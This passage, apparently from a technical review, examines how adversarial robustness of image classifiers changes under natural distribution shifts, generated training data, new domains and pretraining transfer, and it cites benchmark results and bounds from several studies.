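The generated data made no difference to the random forest but clearly hurt the neural network, and data from the generator with the smaller distance hurt it more. On the other task, predicting credit-card defaults, the Wasserstein GAN's distance was about a seventh of the ordinary GAN's, yet the scores were nearly the same. Statistical tests showed no significant difference between the two GANs on either task, but with only three runs, they were very unlikely to detect one.

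The bound cannot predict these results because it holds the classifier fixed, whereas data is added to train a different one. Abeykoon and colleagues also bound the loss of the trained classifier. Their theorem counts the distortion once, but the penalty should be twice the distortion because their proof uses it for both the trained classifier and the best available one. The corrected penalty still only bounds the harm from the generator's errors and does not measure the benefit of the new examples.

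A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose positive inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and negative ones between −10 and 0. The training method puts its threshold midway between the closest examples of opposite classes. If the few real examples include a positive one at 2, a negative one at −1 and none in between, the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier is wrong on 2.5% of inputs.

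Suppose generator A reproduces the real data exactly, except that it moves every input within 2 of the boundary out to a distance of exactly 2. Its W1 distance from each real class is 0.2, but its examples leave the threshold at 0.5. Generator B is exact near the boundary but moves every input more than 5 from the boundary another 4 away. Its W1 distance is 2, ten times as large, yet enough of its examples move the threshold to 0 and eliminate the errors.

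## How robustness changes under natural distribution shifts

A classifier trained only on real images also faces distribution shifts, such as newly collected photographs, fog, or slides prepared by a different hospital. These are the images it must classify, so an engineer cannot reject them for being too far from the training data, as they could with a generator's output.

### How far robust accuracy falls

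Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, measured the effect of natural distribution shifts on 706 networks. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. Nearly all were adversarially trained: 396 for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 239 for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 56 for ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

Of the benchmark's 23 shifts, 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and altered contrast, each at five strengths. The other eight are new image collections, four for each dataset. For example, CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 new photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10, and CIFAR10-R contains artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. A network's score on shifted data gives equal weight to the corruptions and the new collections. Each network needed 80 tests, so Li and colleagues used an attack about 32 times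 faster than AutoAttack. On the original test images, the faster attack's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 for those trained against ℓ2 attacks and 27 for the ImageNet networks. The paper's introduction gives 18, 31 and 24 because its averages also include types of attack that the networks were not trained against. The table shows accuracies in per cent for four of the ℓ∞ networks.

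| Network | Ordinary accuracy, original → shifted | Robust accuracy, original → shifted | Share of robust accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues (EDM images) | 93.2 → 76.0 | 70.7 → 44.4 | 63 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues (PORT) | 87.2 → 69.2 | 62.7 → 40.7 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10, small network with fast adversarial training | 83.3 → 64.9 | 43.3 → 25.3 | 58 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.9 → 45.8 | 59.8 → 23.6 | 39 |

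Li and colleagues point out that more robust networks lose more percentage points of robust accuracy under distribution shift, and conclude that progress on the original test set brings diminishing returns on shifted data. But the more robust CIFAR-10 networks in the table also keep a slightly larger share of their robust accuracy, so they may lose more points only because they start with higher robust accuracy.

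The averages hide large differences between shifts. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, robustness fell by 9 points under Gaussian noise, 30 under fog, 32 under altered contrast and 38 on CIFAR10-R. Part of the drop on CIFAR10-R may come from a change in class proportions, since that dataset has no aeroplanes or horses.

### Whether the original test set predicts the result

For most shifts, a straight line predicts robust accuracy on shifted images from robust accuracy on the original ones very well, with r² above 0.9. We can recover the CIFAR-10 line for ℓ∞ from the figures for individual networks:

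shifted robust accuracy ≈ 0.71 × original robust accuracy − 5.

A 10-point gain in robust accuracy on the original test set therefore comes with a gain of about 7 points on shifted images. This also holds for gains from generated data. For one of Gowal and colleagues' networks, training with DDPM images raised robust accuracy by 9 points on the original images and 7 on shifted ones, and extra real images had almost the same effect.

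*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found such lines for ordinary accuracy, but noted that robustness to ℓ∞ attacks does not follow them because ordinary networks have almost no robustness, however accurate they are. Li and colleagues' finding is compatible with this because they compare robust accuracy on the original data with robust accuracy on the shifted data. When they tried to predict robust accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images from ordinary accuracy on the originals, they found no clear relationship.

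The prediction is much less reliable for CIFAR10-R, noise, fog, contrast and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them. For several of these shifts, it is even less reliable among the stronger networks, which are the ones an engineer would consider. One published network lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, about five times the average loss. Three others trained with the same method had no such drop, so neither the network's original score nor its training method predicted the loss.

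Fitting the line requires labelled images from the new distribution, but these may not be necessary. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks agreed on attacked images, which requires no labels. Agreement on shifted images also followed a line, with r² of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for one kind of noise. This suggests that an existing method for predicting ordinary accuracy from agreement would also work for robust accuracy, at least on those two shifts.

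Li and colleagues also extended their lines to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. Its robust accuracy on shifted images would be 66% for CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 71% for CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 and 43% for ImageNet. These figures may be too high. If Bartoldson and colleagues are right that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed about 90%, the ℓ∞ line gives only 59%. However, a new training method could change the line.

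Training only for corruptions does not help against attacks. A network that led RobustBench's ranking for corrupted images had 83.5% ordinary accuracy on the shifted CIFAR-10 data but 0.5% robust accuracy.

### Retraining on altered images

Changing how images look can also change how robust a network trained on them becomes. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) altered images while preserving their meaning, then trained and tested a new network on each version. One alteration, saturation, pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1. At level 16, it changes 0.6 to about 0.91 and 0.4 to about 0.09, but the objects are still recognisable.

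Networks trained without attacks were almost as accurate on these saturated CIFAR-10 images as on the originals. With adversarial training, robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Reducing saturation below its original level lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%.

Saturation widens the differences between pixel values while the attacker's radius stays the same, which may explain part of the gain. But Ding and colleagues found that the distance between classes does not fully explain it. They rescaled purely black-and-white MNIST digits until the classes were as far apart as in a blurred version. The attack left the networks' predictions unchanged on 98.6% of the black-and-white digits and 91.3% of the blurred ones.

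Two equally easy tasks can differ greatly in robustness. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a cube of side 1 with 3,072 dimensions. If the label depends on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, an attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 can fool the perfect classifier on about 6% of inputs. If the label instead depends on whether the average of all coordinates exceeds 1/2, this figure is at least 92% by Ding and colleagues' bound, because small changes to every coordinate add up.

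These results do not contradict Theorem 1, which compares one fixed classifier on two distributions. Ding and colleagues compare two classifiers, each on the distribution it was trained for. The theorem does imply that the highest average robustness any classifier can reach differs by at most cwd between the two versions of the data. But saturation at level 16 moves some pixel values by as much as 0.33, ten times the attack radius. Unless the images can be paired so that they differ much less than each image differs from its saturated version, the bound is easily large enough to allow the observed change.

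### New domains and a new hospital

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, did keep the classifier fixed. They trained each network on several domains and tested it on one excluded from training. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches; VLCS contains photographs from four collections; and TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras at different locations. For Camelyon17, they trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and tested them on images from another. The table gives results for adversarial training, in per cent, with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

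| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy, training domains → new domain | Robust accuracy, training domains → new domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 92.8 → 75.3 | 76.0 → 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 72.0 → 52.2 | 52.3 → 34.0 |
| VLCS | 79.7 → 69.2 | 58.8 → 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 71.6 → 27.5 | 52.9 → 4.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.3 → 91.4 | 83.3 → 61.0 |

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. This fairly summarises the results on the first three datasets, where robust accuracy fell by about as many points as ordinary accuracy, but not those on TerraIncognita, where hardly any robustness was left.

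The hospital result is more worrying in practice because ordinary accuracy fell by only 4 points while robust accuracy fell by 22. An engineer who checked only ordinary accuracy at the new hospital would have missed most of the problem. With TRADES, a different form of adversarial training, robust accuracy fell by 18 points.

Visual similarity did not predict how well robustness transferred. On PACS, certified robustness transferred best to photographs, even though they had the highest FID from the other three domains. A possible reason is that the networks had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The comparison provides little evidence about cwd because it involves only four domains and its certificates cover shifting and rescaling an image rather than norm-bounded perturbations.

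### More training data

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered test images with geometric masks, added objects, colour changes, corruptions and artistic styles, and counted how often these changes made a model misclassify an image it had previously classified correctly.

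This error rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data, but models trained on more data also tended to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data accounted for a drop of only 0.46 points, and a tenfold increase in parameters for a drop of 12.5. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, data alone accounted for about 2 points. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and had an error rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as many.

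Their alterations have no perturbation radius and are not found by using the model's gradients to search for the worst change. The study therefore measures resistance to unusual images, and its figures cannot be compared with robust accuracy at a given ε.

### Robustness learned in pretraining

The classes often change too. For example, an engineer may take a network trained on a large dataset, replace its last layer and train the new layer for another task. Theorem 1 does not apply here, because the classifier changes and there may be no way to match the old classes with the new ones.

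Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a bound for this case. Let g(x) be the features that the pretrained network computes and W the weights of the new last layer. An attack can change the output only by changing the features, so apart from sampling error,

robust loss ≤ ordinary loss + C · ‖W‖ · E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ].

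All averages are over the new task's data. C is a Lipschitz constant for the loss as a function of the network's output. For cross-entropy, C is 2 and ‖W‖ is the length of the longest row of W. The last factor is the features' sensitivity to attack. The sampling term shrinks like 1/√n and requires an upper limit on the loss.

The shift affects the bound only through the sensitivity, which an engineer can estimate from unlabelled images of the new task. The bound does not include a distance between the old data and the new.

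The sensitivity on the pretraining data gives a bound on the sensitivity on the new images, but the bound is probably too loose to help. If the features change by at most L_g times the distance between two inputs, the sensitivity changes by at most 2L_g times that distance. By duality, its average on the new images is then at most its average on the pretraining images plus 2L_g · W1. The sensitivity can never exceed L_g · ε, so this bound helps only if W1 is less than ε/2, which is very unlikely for two different image datasets.

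Nern and colleagues tested two adversarially pretrained networks, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet, on three new tasks. On their own pretraining data, the CIFAR-100 network had a sensitivity of 1.0 and the ImageNet network 1.27. Sensitivities are comparable only within one network.

| Pretraining → new task | Sensitivity on new images | Robust accuracy, new last layer only (%) | Robust accuracy, all layers retrained (%) |
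| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.11 | 56.2 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image (scenes) | 1.05 | 56.8 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 38.4 |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0 | 63.5 |
| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 85.3 | 85.8 |

With a new last layer, the ImageNet network had lower robust accuracy on tasks where its features were more sensitive. Its features were very sensitive on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, whose small images had to be enlarged. Retraining every layer helped on those two datasets, but it removed most of the CIFAR-100 network's robustness on two of the three tasks. Training only a new last layer kept that robustness but gave lower ordinary accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 70.9%, compared with 94.2% when all layers were retrained.

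The sensitivity is more useful than the bound. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the bound allows an attack to raise the loss by up to 8.6, but the measured increase was 0.74. Penalising large weights in the last layer halved the bound and reduced the measured increase to 0.46.

*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sensitivity with a contrastive loss, which is low when an image and its attacked version have similar features and different images have dissimilar ones. If similarity is measured by the cosine between feature vectors of length 1, the distance between two vectors is √(2 − 2 · cosine), so a cosine of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.2. The distance between the features of an image and those of its attacked version, multiplied by a Lipschitz constant for the rest of the network, is an upper bound on the extra loss under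 attack.

Liu and colleagues use this to train a small network that cleans images before they enter a frozen pretrained model, which needs no adversarial training. The bound may be very loose here because "the rest of the network" includes the whole pretrained model.

### A measurement that would test the theory

None of these studies measured a Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted images alongside the loss of robustness. Alhamoud and colleagues came closest with FID, which compares features rather than pixels. Sehwag and colleagues compared a Wasserstein distance with the loss of robustness, but only for artificial Gaussian classes.

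Corrupted test sets would be the easiest to start with. Each corrupted image comes from a known original with the same label, so class proportions match and the pairs provide a coupling within each class. The average distance between an original and its corrupted version is therefore an upper bound on cwd. This average also avoids the slow convergence of the usual sample estimate. With 10,000 images, its standard error is a hundredth of the standard deviation of the distances. A robust discriminator would give a lower bound, 4 · ARC, provided its measured accuracy under attack is not too high.

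The other half of the experiment is to estimate average robustness on both sets for many fixed networks, using attacks for upper bounds and certificates for lower bounds. The open questions are how large the change in average robustness usually is as a fraction of cwd, and whether corruptions with a larger cwd do more harm.

Comparing different corruptions is a harder test than comparing strengths of the same corruption, where distance and damage would probably both increase. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 typically changes at least one of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.3. Halving the contrast of an image whose values run from 0 to 1 around a mean of 0.5 changes no value by more than 0.25. If the benchmark's corruptions are roughly this strong, these two have similar ℓ∞ distances. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks lost more than three times as many points under the contrast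 corruption as under Gaussian noise.

Moves of this size are also far larger than the usual radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, so the guarantee would probably be vacuous. A useful guarantee requires much weaker shifts. For example, if every image becomes brighter by 2/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 on the brighter images must be at least as high as robust accuracy at 10/255 on the originals.

Datasets of new photographs, such as CIFAR-10.1, have no matching originals. CIFAR-10.1 has about 200 images per class, so a sample estimate of cwd would be mostly sampling error, and a discriminator's lower bound on cwd may be the best measurement available.
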